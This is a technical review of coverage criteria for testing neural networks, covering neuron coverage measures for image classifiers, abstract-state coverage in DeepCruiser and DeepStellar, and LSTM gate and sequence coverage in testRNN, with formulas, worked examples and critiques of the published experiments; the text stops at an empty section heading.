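# Coverage Criteria for Recurrent Networks, Transformers and Language Models

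## What a coverage measure counts inside a neural network

A coverage criterion for a neural network scores a set of test inputs, called the test suite, by how much of the network's interior they exercise. The tester chooses what to count as a coverage unit, such as a neuron, runs the suite, and reports the number or share of units exercised. The idea comes from testing ordinary programs. Software engineers applied it first to image classifiers, in 2017, and later to recurrent networks, transformers and language models. Researchers throughout this work have asked whether a suite with a higher score finds more failures (wrong or forbidden outputs) and whether any score could justify ending testing.

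### From lines of code to neurons

In an ordinary program, statement coverage is the share of instructions that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of branches, such as the two ways out of an "if", that at least one test takes. Low coverage is more informative than full coverage. If a bug sits behind a condition that holds for a single unusual input value, and no test supplies that value, the tests will miss the bug, but a coverage report will list the line as never run. Full coverage proves much less, since a line can work for one value and crash on the next. Industry still relies on coverage. For example, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a space-engineering standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage at two critical levels.

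A neural network's code is mostly a fixed series of matrix operations, and practically every input runs all of it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that started the field, measured this on fifteen networks that handled digits, photographs, driving, PDF files and Android apps. For every network, ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the lines of Python. Line coverage doesn't measure what a network has learned, which is stored in its weights. The paper therefore proposed the neuron as the counterpart of the program statement, since both take the results of earlier steps and pass on a new result. The same ten inputs exercised at most 34% of any network's neurons.

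Their illustration was an image classifier with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things. Ordinary photographs seldom activate both, so if the classifier mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, ordinary testing will probably miss it. (Oddly, a count of neurons would miss it too. One photograph of a face and one of a red car are enough to activate both neurons, and the clown then adds nothing to the score.)

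The analogy has other weaknesses. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, objected that an "unactivated" neuron can still affect the prediction, whereas a statement that does not run does nothing, and that the outputs of neurons in one layer tend to rise and fall together. Neuron coverage also requires someone to decide which output values count, because a neuron outputs a number rather than simply running or not running as a statement does.

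### What there is to count in each kind of network

The image classifiers in these early papers are stacks of layers. Each neuron adds up weighted outputs from the layer below, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer, so each neuron has one value per image.

A recurrent network processes a sequence, say the words of a film review, one item at a time and with the same weights at every step. It keeps a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, and computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next item:

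hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A 200-word review therefore produces 200 hidden states. A tester can count individual numbers in these vectors. Alternatively, the tester can group similar vectors into abstract states, then count those states and the transitions between them.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with a second vector, the cell state, and three gates. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. The forget gate f multiplies the old cell state, the input gate i multiplies the proposed new content g, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell reaches the hidden state:

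cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

A forget value near 0 erases that entry of the memory, and a value near 1 keeps it. A coverage measure can therefore also count gate values and changes in the cell. In a footnote, Ma and colleagues handle recurrent networks by laying a certain number of steps out side by side ("unrolling" the network) and proceeding as before. Yuan and colleagues did this with an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and counted 129 layers and 32,769 neurons. Most of those neurons are the same units repeated at later steps, so the total depends on how many steps the tester unrolls.

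A transformer, the design behind current language models, holds one hidden state for every token (a word or a piece of one) and updates these states in each layer. Attention heads compute weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and the units in the middle of that block are usually called the transformer's neurons. Testers can count the neurons, the attention weights, the hidden states, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite hidden states as a few active features out of many. Since each neuron has one value per token, the tester needs a rule for combining them. If one token above the threshold is enough to cover a neuron, a 500-token prompt gives each neuron 500 chances to be covered, compared with ten for a ten-token prompt. Long prompts will then tend to cover more neurons,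 regardless of how well the model answers them.

### Seven criteria and their formulas

Let N be the set of neurons and |N| their number, T the test suite, and φ(x, n) the output of neuron n on test x. Neuron coverage (NC), from Pei and colleagues, is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold t:

NC(T) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

*DeepXplore* is most sensibly read as counting a neuron as covered if "at least one input" activates it, the wording in its description of the experiments. Its printed formula instead has "for all x", which would count only neurons that every test activates. Coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold, t. For the comparison with code coverage, Pei and colleagues rescaled outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and set t at 0.75. The full MNIST handwritten-digit test set then covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons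 in three digit classifiers, while the test set for PDF malware reached 100%.

Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a range. They ran the training data through the network and recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron, low(n) and high(n). K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts that range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests hit:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ (number of n's sections that some x in T hits) / (k · |N|)

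Here too, coverage depends on the choice of k as well as on the tests. On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, 10,000 ordinary test images gave 68.5% coverage with k at 1,000 and 37.2% with k at 10,000.

Two further scores count excursions outside the range, on the theory that extreme values mark unusual cases. Let U be the number of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and D the number that some test pushes below low(n). Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) uses both ends and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) only the upper one:

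NBC(T) = (U + D) / (2 · |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

A score of 100% may be impossible here because many networks use ReLU, a function that turns every negative sum into zero. If a ReLU neuron's lowest training output was zero, no input can take it lower.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) and top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) depend on rank within a layer. Write top(x, l) for the k neurons with the largest outputs in layer l on test x:

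TKNC(T) = |{neurons that belong to top(x, l) for some x in T and some layer l}| / |N|

TKNP(T) = number of different lists (top(x, 1), top(x, 2), …, top(x, last layer)) over all x in T

TKNP is a plain count of combinations, with no percentage.

Yuan and colleagues dropped cut-offs altogether. Their neural coverage (NLC) takes every pair of neurons in a layer and computes the covariance over the suite, a measure of how far two outputs vary together; for a neuron paired with itself, this is the variance. It averages the absolute values over all pairs and adds up the layers, where mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l:

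NLC(T) = Σₗ (1 / mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

More varied activity gives a higher number. There is no threshold to set, and no upper limit either.

### Four neurons, four tests

In a made-up example, a network has one layer of four neurons whose outputs on the training data ranged from 0 to 1, and the threshold for neuron coverage (NC) is 0.5.

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Answer | NC so far |
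|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | right | 25% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | right | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | right | 75% |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | right | 100% |

Tests A to C cover three of the four neurons. Test D covers the last one and the network answers it correctly, so NC reaches 100% without any test finding a failure. Suppose a fifth input activates only neurons 1 and 2, and the network answers it incorrectly. This input doesn't raise NC, so a tester who keeps only the inputs that do would discard the only failure found.

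Three of the other six criteria behave the same way on this table. Adding test D raises KMNC with two sections per neuron from 7/8 to 8/8, TKNC with k = 1 from 3/4 to 4/4, and TKNP from three patterns to four. NBC and SNAC stay at zero because no output leaves the training range. NLC falls from 0.056 to 0.054, even though no test was removed from the suite.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, regard that drop as disqualifying. They require that a coverage criterion never fall when the tester adds tests, not depend on the order of the tests, and have a known maximum. Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the drop and updated NLC only when a new input raised it, but this makes the result depend on the order. In Kim and colleagues' example, inputs that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 produce a variance of 100, and later inputs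 that give +5 and −5 don't change it. If the +5 and −5 pair comes first, the final value is 62.5. The effect was smaller on real image classifiers, where the lowest NLC across 20 shuffles of the same test set was between 0.84% and 10.42% below the highest, depending on the model and the data. The sum over layers also mostly reflects the last layer, which supplied more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues checked.

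### Four uses of a score

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes several uses for coverage, and a criterion can work well for one and be useless for another.

The oldest use of a coverage measure is to grade how thorough a test suite is. Scores can be compared fairly only between suites of the same size, run on the same network with the same settings.

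Choosing or ranking tests matters when inputs are plentiful and correct labels are expensive. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on test ranking, points out that KMNC gives almost every individual test the same score. One image gives each neuron one value, which falls into one of that neuron's k sections, so each test on its own scores about 1/k. Ranking by KMNC therefore means repeatedly picking the test that adds the most coverage to those already chosen.

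Coverage can also guide the generation of new tests, usually by altering existing inputs and keeping the variants that reach something new. The tool that Pei and colleagues built follows the gradient to make several networks trained for the same task disagree and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. They count each disagreement as a failure. In three runs on 2,000 digit images, the tool found 776, 680 and 658 disagreements with the goal of activating new neurons, and 871, 789 and 734 without that goal. Pei and colleagues accept the lower yield because they judge the inputs to be more diverse. They measured diversity as the average distance from each generated image to the image it started from, which in one run was 283.3 with the goal and 237.9 without it. This shows that the images had moved further, but not that they exposed different faults.

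Deciding when to stop testing is the most demanding use of a coverage measure, because it requires a maximum and some reason to think that reaching it indicates enough testing. The tool of Pei and colleagues can stop at a desired level of NC. On the digit classifiers, it reached 100%, excluding the fully connected layers, in about seven seconds from nine starting images. From 2,000 starting images, it found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements per classifier, so stopping at 100% would have missed nearly all of them. NLC has no maximum and therefore cannot serve as a stopping rule, though Kim and colleagues grant that it could still guide a test generator.

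### Suite size and the dispute over image networks

NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC and TKNP never fall when a tester adds inputs to a suite, and they usually rise whether or not the new inputs reveal failures. Because of this suite-size effect, an experiment that compares a small suite with a large one gives little evidence about failures unless it controls for size.

Ma and colleagues tested the range and top-k criteria with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model err. They compared a suite of 10,000 ordinary digit images with one that contained the same images plus 10,000 adversarial ones. On the classifier LeNet-4, adding the images from one attack raised KMNC from 39.7% to 52.3%. They did not test the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary images instead, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from doubling the size of the suite. For TKNP, doubling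 explains nearly all of the rise. On ResNet-50, a large photograph classifier, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns, and 10,000 images produced 9,998 under two of the three attacks. Nearly every image had its own pattern, so TKNP did little more than count images.

NBC does better because suite size cannot explain how it differs between attacks. With suites of equal size on the same network, it rose from 4.1% to 11.5% under one attack (BIM) but only to 4.7% under another (CW). But CW images are also built to make the model err, so NBC seems to have depended more on how an attack distorts an image than on whether the model gets it wrong.

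The LSTM experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows the size effect most clearly. They repeatedly shuffled the words of 100 film reviews to build two junk suites, one as large as the real test set of 17,500 reviews and another ten times that size. The real reviews raised KMNC (k at 10) by 7.68% over the training data, the small junk suite by 3.69% and the large one by 12.11%. On most of the older criteria, the large junk suite scored higher than the real reviews. On NLC, the real reviews scored far higher, at 1,279.81 against 132.99 for the large junk suite, but size still had an effect, as the score rose twelvefold from 11.01 for the small junk suite.

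By then researchers had been arguing over image networks for two years. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributed the early successes to the search for adversarial examples rather than to high coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised NC and got fewer defects, less natural images and more skewed predictions. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained models on coverage-guided tests. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that model quality did not improve as coverage rose, and that the coverage-guided tool was less effective than a plain gradient attack. Together with the junk reviews,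 these results indicate that the older criteria tracked the size of a test suite more closely than its ability to find failures. Guo and colleagues connect a slight dip in publications in 2021 with this scepticism, and date the recovery to 2022, when new kinds of criteria began to appear. Nearly all of the debate concerned image classifiers, with adversarial examples as the failures. A controlled test on transformer language models did not come until 2026.

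## DeepCruiser and DeepStellar: counting abstract states and transitions in recurrent networks

In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) avoided unrolling recurrent networks by counting regions of the hidden-state space, which stay the same however long the input is. They presented their criteria as the first designed specifically for recurrent networks and tested them on a speech recogniser. Their 2019 paper, *DeepStellar*, simplified the underlying model, changed some of the criteria, and added image classifiers and a comparison with other test-generation methods.

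### From hidden states to a grid

Both methods start by running training data through a trained network and saving the hidden state after every step, in order, so each input produces a sequence of vectors. This takes little programming. The DeepStellar *tool demo* explains that Keras, a neural-network library, returns the hidden states of every step once the user sets one option. However, the saved states take up a lot of storage. For DeepSpeech 0.3.0, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, 20% of the training data produced about 90 billion numbers, or roughly 44 million hidden states of 2,048 numbers each.

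Dividing all 2,048 dimensions directly is impractical, because splitting each one in half gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ regions. The tester therefore applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the recorded hidden states spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The tester keeps the first k directions and describes every hidden state by its k positions along them. Two hidden states that differ only in the discarded directions become identical. Neither paper reports how much of the total spread the kept directions account for, so it's hard to know how much information this step loses. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, suspect that PCA with a fixed grid loses patterns in the data, and group hidden states by clustering instead. Du and colleagues chose a grid because it takes much less computation than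 clustering on networks of this size.

To build the grid, the tester takes the lowest and highest training value on each direction d and cuts the range into m equal intervals. Interval i, counting from 0, runs from

low_d + i · (high_d − low_d) / m

to

low_d + (i + 1) · (high_d − low_d) / m

With k directions, this gives mᵏ grid cells (unrelated to an LSTM's cell state). All hidden states in the same grid cell count as one abstract state.

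Suppose k is 2, m is 5, and the training values on both directions run from −10 to 10, so each interval is 4 wide. A hidden state at (3.5, −7) falls into interval 3 on the first direction and interval 0 on the second, which is cell (3, 0). If the next hidden state is at (1.5, −5), which is in cell (2, 1), the tester records a transition from (3, 0) to (2, 1). Du and colleagues measure the distance between two cells by adding up the differences in their interval numbers, so the distance here is 2.

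### With and without the input

Once the tester has counted all the moves, DeepStellar turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one:

P(s′ given s) = (moves from s to s′) / (all moves out of s)

DeepCruiser used a Markov decision process, which also takes into account the input x that arrived at that step:

P(s′ given s and x) = (moves from s to s′ on input x) / (all moves out of s on input x)

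Suppose a speech recogniser passes through abstract state A 100 times on the training data. On 60 of those times the next slice of sound is loud and the network moves to state B. On the other 40 the next slice is quiet and the network stays in A. The Markov chain records a 60% chance of moving to B, regardless of the input. The decision process records a 100% chance after a loud slice and 0% after a quiet one. If a test then sends the network from A to B on a quiet slice, a tester can tell from the decision process, but not from the chain, that this never happened in training.

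Labelling transitions with inputs requires the tester to group the inputs as well as the hidden states, because the slices of sound that enter a speech recogniser are vectors of continuous numbers. Two DeepCruiser criteria use these input groups. Input space coverage compares how many different groups the tests supply at each abstract state with how many the training data supplied there. Weighted input coverage adds the probabilities of the transitions that follow. But in DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues evaluated only basic state coverage, which ignores inputs, and in DeepStellar they dropped the input labels altogether. In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a short companion paper on the DeepStellar tool, Du, Xie and colleagues listed labelling the transitions with inputs as future work. So the group did not test whether the labels help to find failures.

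Transition labels are harder to keep in language models because the input at each step is one of a very large number of tokens. For this reason, *ReGA* (2025), which describes a safeguard for language models, rejects token-labelled transitions as infeasible and uses a plain Markov chain. *LUNA* (2023) and *PoLLMgraph* (2024) also apply PCA and a grid to the hidden states of language models. PoLLMgraph does this to detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements) rather than to score a test suite.

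### The five DeepStellar criteria

Write S_train for the set of abstract states that the training data visits, and S_T for the set that the test suite T visits. Basic state coverage (BSCov) is the share of the training states that the tests also visit:

BSCov(T) = |S_T ∩ S_train| / |S_train|

Weighted state coverage (WSCov) gives each abstract state a weight w(s). By default, w(s) is the share of all training hidden states that fall into s:

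WSCov(T) = (Σ w(s) over s in S_T ∩ S_train) / (Σ w(s) over s in S_train)

With the default weights, the denominator is 1 and the score is the share of training hidden states that lie in cells the tests reached. Du and colleagues also tried inverting the weights so that rarely visited states count more.

The n-step state boundary coverage (n-SBCov) deals with cells that the training data never entered. Let B_n be the set of empty cells at most n steps from a training state:

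n-SBCov(T) = |S_T ∩ B_n| / |B_n|

The remaining two criteria count moves. With M_train and M_T as the sets of distinct transitions that the training data and the tests make, basic transition coverage (BTCov) is

BTCov(T) = |M_T ∩ M_train| / |M_train|

Full BTCov implies full BSCov, because tests that cover every transition also visit every state. Weighted transition coverage (WTCov) is BTCov with a weight on each transition.

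Here is an example with two dimensions and five intervals, which gives 25 cells. The figures are made up.

| Criterion | Training data | Tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSCov | visits 16 cells | visit 10 of the 16 | 62.5% |
| WSCov | puts 95% of its hidden states in those 10 cells | visit the same 10 | 95% |
| 1-SBCov | leaves 9 cells empty, each next to a visited one | enter 2 of the 9 | 22.2% |
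| BTCov | makes 40 distinct moves | make 18 of the 40 | 45% |

The same tests can score very high or very low, depending on the criterion. BSCov doesn't count the two tests' visits to empty cells, so a separate boundary score is needed to measure them. Whether a low score is a problem depends on what the missed cells contain. Six cells that together hold 5% of the training states might represent rare but important situations, or noise at the edge of the range.

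The printed definition of WTCov doesn't match the published scores. Du and colleagues set the default weight of a move to its transition probability. The probabilities out of any one abstract state add up to 1, so a state that the training data visited once carries as much weight as one it visited a million times. Tests can only cover moves out of states that they visit, so WTCov could exceed BSCov only by a small margin, which comes from states where a sequence ends and no move follows. But on a grid with six dimensions and 20 intervals, for example, 100 speech recordings scored 1.7% on BSCov and 5.1% on WTCov. The printed definition is probably a mistake, and the experiments probably weighted each move by its share of all training moves, in the same way as for states.

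### How the grid grows

The number of cells is mᵏ. With ten intervals per dimension, three dimensions give 1,000 cells, six give a million, and ten give ten billion. Du and colleagues tried 13 grids on each of four networks and counted the cells that the training data reached. The table shows four of these grids for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an earlier version of the recogniser with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, and for an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits.

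| Dimensions, intervals | Cells in the grid | Reached, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | Reached, digit LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 1,000 | 595 | 632 |
| 3, 80 | 512,000 | 183,724 | 78,259 |
| 6, 10 | 1,000,000 | 65,550 | 24,276 |
| 6, 40 | 4,096,000,000 | 15,804,002 | 194,765 |

BSCov remains computable on a huge grid because its denominator counts only the cells that the training data reached, so the empty cells never have to be listed. But the training data can reach only a small part of a very fine grid. Ten dimensions with ten intervals each would give ten billion cells, and the 44 million hidden states from DeepSpeech 0.3.0 could fill at most 0.44% of them. Most of the empty cells would be empty because the sample was too small, and ordinary new recordings would keep landing in them. Boundary coverage, which is supposed to measure unseen behaviour, would then mostly measure ordinary behaviour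 that the sample missed.

The denominator of boundary coverage also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A single cell in the middle of the grid has 62 other cells within three steps in three dimensions, and 1,560 in ten. Even on three-dimensional grids, the highest 3-SBCov in the published results for the digit LSTM is 2.0%.

Transitions also become sparse on the finest grid in the table, where the digit LSTM has 194,765 abstract states and 213,978 distinct transitions, or about 1.1 per state. A typical state has a single successor, so the Markov chain has little to average over, and a test can cover a transition only by following a training sequence very closely.

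A coarse grid has the opposite problem. With two dimensions and five intervals, 100 digit images gave the LSTM a BSCov of 85.7%, and adding 10,000 adversarial images did not change it.

### Speech: distance from the original recording

The DeepCruiser experiments tested the English model of DeepSpeech 0.3.0 and counted a transcript as a failure if its word error rate (the number of mistakes relative to the number of words spoken) exceeded a threshold. Du and colleagues started from 100 recordings that the recogniser transcribed perfectly. They altered these with eight operations, such as adding white noise, shifting the pitch or filtering out high frequencies, and assumed that the correct transcript stayed the same. To keep this assumption reasonable, they allowed at most one change each to volume, speed and clarity.

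Du and colleagues made 100 variants of each recording and compared every variant with its original using the Jaccard index, which is the number of abstract states that both recordings visit divided by the number that at least one visits. With three dimensions and ten intervals, more than 90% of the variants scored 0.3 or higher. With 100 intervals, more than 85% scored 0.1 or lower, so a fine grid separates recordings that sound the same to a person. Variants with more transcription errors tended to share fewer states with their originals, a correlation that Du and colleagues call strong based on scatter plots.

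DeepStellar reports the rank correlation between state similarity and the difference in transcripts, where −1 would mean that less similar trails always went with more different transcripts. For the same recogniser, it was between −0.36 and −0.62, depending on the grid. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, it ranged from −0.06 on the finest grid to −0.54. These correlations are moderate at best, and they concern pairs of recordings rather than test suites. A badly transcribed variant can visit very different states from its original and still add nothing to the suite's coverage if other tests have already visited those states.

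Similarity works better for flagging single inputs. Du and colleagues compared a suspicious input with reference inputs that lead to the same output, on the theory that a panda the network mistakes for a gorilla will produce a different trace in the network from a real gorilla. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1, the best grid separated adversarial recordings from ordinary ones with an area under the ROC curve of 89%. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but it is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The best result on the digit LSTM was 97%. Performance depends heavily on the grid. With six dimensions and 20 intervals, the state-based detector fell to 50% on speech, which is no better than chance.

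DeepCruiser also generated tests for 12 hours, keeping the altered recordings that reached new states. BSCov rose from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest of the four grids and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest, and average word error rates were higher with the finer grids. Du and colleagues conclude that covering more states exposes more errors. The experiment can't support this, because they report no run that altered recordings at random for the same 12 hours, and they didn't fix the number of tests. With a finer grid, more recordings also count as new, so the tool keeps more of them and alters them again. The accumulated distortions alone could raise the error rate.

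### Speech: suites of equal size

Only one comparison in the two papers holds suite size fixed. Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed correctly and expanded them into two suites of 1,200 recordings each. One suite added 1,100 mildly altered recordings. The other added 1,100 adversarial recordings, built to make the recogniser output one of 11 chosen commands. Generating the adversarial recordings took 12 days on four graphics processors.

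| Grid (dimensions, intervals) | Criterion | 100 originals | With 1,100 altered | With 1,100 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | BSCov | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3, 10 | BTCov | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6, 10 | BSCov | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6, 10 | BTCov | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 6, 20 | BSCov | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| 6, 20 | BTCov | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On the coarse grid, BSCov is slightly higher for the mildly altered recordings, so it doesn't detect the attack. On the two finer grids, the adversarial suite has clearly higher state coverage, and suite size can't explain the difference. Size still has a large effect. With six dimensions and ten intervals, adding the adversarial recordings to the originals raises BSCov by 21.7 points, while adding only the mildly altered ones raises it by 12.3. The two suites also tie on BTCov on the finest grid, where WTCov is higher for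 the mildly altered suite, at 9.1% against 6.2%.

The results on the finer grids are weak evidence that coverage detects failures, because some of the mildly altered recordings also have transcription errors. Du and colleagues suggest that the adversarial suite scores higher because its errors are larger. An attack that turns any sentence into a fixed command probably pushes the hidden states much further than an ordinary transcription error does, so the score may depend on the kind of attack, as NBC did on image classifiers.

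The corresponding experiment on digits has no such control. Adding 10,000 adversarial images to 100 originals raised the LSTM's BSCov from 54.6% to 81.8% on the grid with three dimensions and ten intervals, and its BTCov from 15.1% to 60.3%, but the second suite is 101 times as large as the first. Du and colleagues had already generated 10,000 altered digits that would have served as the control, but left them out of this comparison because the network classified them all correctly.

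### Digits: generating tests for six hours

The last DeepStellar experiment uses coverage to guide a search for failures. The tool starts with 100 digit images that the network classifies correctly, picks one, and applies a small change, such as a rotation or a shift in contrast, that shouldn't alter which digit a person sees. If the network now gives a wrong answer, the image counts as a failure. If the answer is right, the tool queues the image for further changes when it reaches a new abstract state (or, in a separate run, a new transition) and otherwise discards it.

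Du and colleagues ran this on the LSTM and on a GRU, a recurrent network with a simpler set of gates. They compared it with random testing without coverage guidance and with DeepTest, an existing tool that unrolls the network and is guided by neuron coverage. Each run lasted six hours, by which time the scores had roughly levelled off. The results are averages over five runs on the three-dimensional grid with ten intervals.

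| Network | Result | 100 seeds | State-guided | Transition-guided | Random | DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BSCov | 54.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| LSTM | BTCov | 15.1% | 53.4% | 96.4% | 73.9% | 26.2% |
| LSTM | Failures | – | 87,596 | 41,614 | 2,219 | 300 |
| GRU | BSCov | 63.2% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 88.8% | 69.0% |
| GRU | BTCov | 14.4% | 42.8% | 93.9% | 71.8% | 21.3% |
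| GRU | Failures | – | 69,777 | 35,228 | 19,738 | 244 |

The state-guided search found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. On both networks, it found close to 300 times as many as DeepTest. This is the best evidence in either paper that counting abstract states has a practical use.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that a higher score means more failures. On both networks, the transition-guided search ended with far higher BTCov than the state-guided search and practically the same BSCov, but found about half as many failures. Random testing also had higher BTCov than the state-guided search on both networks, with far fewer failures. Of the four LSTM runs, the one with the most failures had only the third-highest final BTCov.

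The comparison also gave each method six hours of computing rather than a fixed number of tests. The published table doesn't include how many images each method generated, so nobody can calculate a failure rate per test from it. Computing coverage takes time, so a guided run may have tried fewer images and found failures in a larger share of them, or it may have repeatedly revisited a small queue of fragile images. The failure counts suggest the second possibility but don't settle it. They count distinct misclassified images, and 87,596 failures from 100 starting digits is an average of 876 per digit. Many of them could be near-copies that expose the same weakness.

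## testRNN and RNN-Test: counting gate, cell and sequence behaviour in LSTM networks

testRNN and RNN-Test, two tools from 2019, track how much memory an LSTM keeps at each step, how sharply its hidden state changes, and which values its memory takes. The grids of DeepCruiser and DeepStellar group whole hidden states and don't include the gates that produced them.

### The forget gate and the cell state

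An LSTM computes its forget gate at step t from the previous hidden state and the new input:

fₜ = σ(W_f · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)

[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] is the two vectors joined end to end, W_f and b_f are weights learned in training, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate then multiplies the old cell state entry by entry.

Small differences in the forget value matter a lot when it is near 1. If the value for one memory entry stays at 0.9 for ten steps, 35% of the original content is left, compared with 90% if it stays at 0.99.

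### Cell, gate and sequence coverage

In *testRNN*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) use "cell" to mean one time step of the LSTM layer. A 28-row digit image that the network reads row by row passes through 28 cells. Cell coverage and gate coverage both use the time step as their unit.

For cell coverage, the tester adds up the positive entries of the hidden state, giving ξₜ⁺, and the negative entries, giving ξₜ⁻. The change at step t is

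Δξₜ = |ξₜ⁺ − ξₜ₋₁⁺| + |ξₜ⁻ − ξₜ₋₁⁻|

A step counts as covered if Δξₜ exceeds a threshold α_h on at least one test, and the score is the share of steps covered. Because the formula compares sums, changes that cancel out do not affect it. If one entry falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while another rises from 0.4 to 0.7, Δξₜ is zero.

Gate coverage works the same way on Rₜ, the average of the forget gate's values at step t. A step counts as covered if Rₜ exceeds a threshold α_f. Huang and colleagues call Rₜ the "forget rate", but a high value means the network kept most of its memory. A step at which the network wipes its memory therefore adds nothing to the score.

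Sequence coverage tracks the sums over several steps. The tester divides the possible values of ξₜ⁺ into two or three ranges, gives each range a letter, and writes the sequence of letters as a string. The score is the fraction of possible strings that the tests produce. Negative sequence coverage does the same with ξₜ⁻.

Here is a made-up sequence of five steps in an LSTM with three hidden units, starting from a hidden state of zeros. The thresholds are α_h = 1 and α_f = 0.85. Each step gets the letter *a* if ξₜ⁺ is below 1 and *b* if it is above 1.

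| Step | Hidden state | ξₜ⁺ | ξₜ⁻ | Δξₜ | Rₜ | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | a |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.5, 0.4) | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.90 | b |
| 3 | (0.4, −0.5, 0.7) | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.80 | b |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.50 | b |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | a |

Steps 2 and 4 pass the threshold for cell coverage, so the score is 2/5, or 40%. Steps 2 and 5 pass the threshold for gate coverage, which also gives 40%. The string is abbba, one of 2⁵ = 32 possible strings, so positive sequence coverage is 1/32, or 3.1%.

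One test could in principle cover all five steps for cell and gate coverage. But each test produces only one string, so full sequence coverage needs at least 32 tests here, or 243 with a three-letter alphabet.

### What the user has to set

In the example, with the same test and network, lowering α_h from 1 to 0.8 raises cell coverage to 60%, and raising it to 1.15 cuts coverage to 20%. For the digit classifier in the tool paper, Huang and colleagues set α_h to 6 and α_f to 0.85, and used two letters. They also had to choose a window of steps, because the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Three letters over all 28 rows would give about 23 trillion strings. They used steps 19 to 24, which give 64 strings with two letters.

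*Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the method at length. Their 2021 revision, which a journal published as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), renamed cell coverage as step-wise coverage (SC), gate coverage as boundary coverage (BC), and sequence coverage as temporal coverage (TC). The new definitions can apply to any of the LSTM's internal vectors, although the experiments still use the forget gate for BC and the hidden state for SC and TC. The thresholds now apply to rescaled values, and Huang and colleagues set them at 0.8 for BC and 0.6 for SC. For TC, they shorten the curve over the chosen window to five points and then assign each point one of three letters, which gives 243 possible strings whatever the window's length.

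*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a user's guide by the same group, lists neuron coverage (NC) alongside the three criteria. In the revised paper, NC serves only as a comparison.

Huang and colleagues argue that, with ideal settings, TC is the most demanding criterion, so no test suite could score higher on TC than on BC or SC. They add that this doesn't hold for the settings they used, and in one of their runs on digits, TC reached 90% while BC reached only 48%. Because the thresholds were chosen by hand, 90% on one criterion can't be compared with 90% on another.

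### What testRNN found

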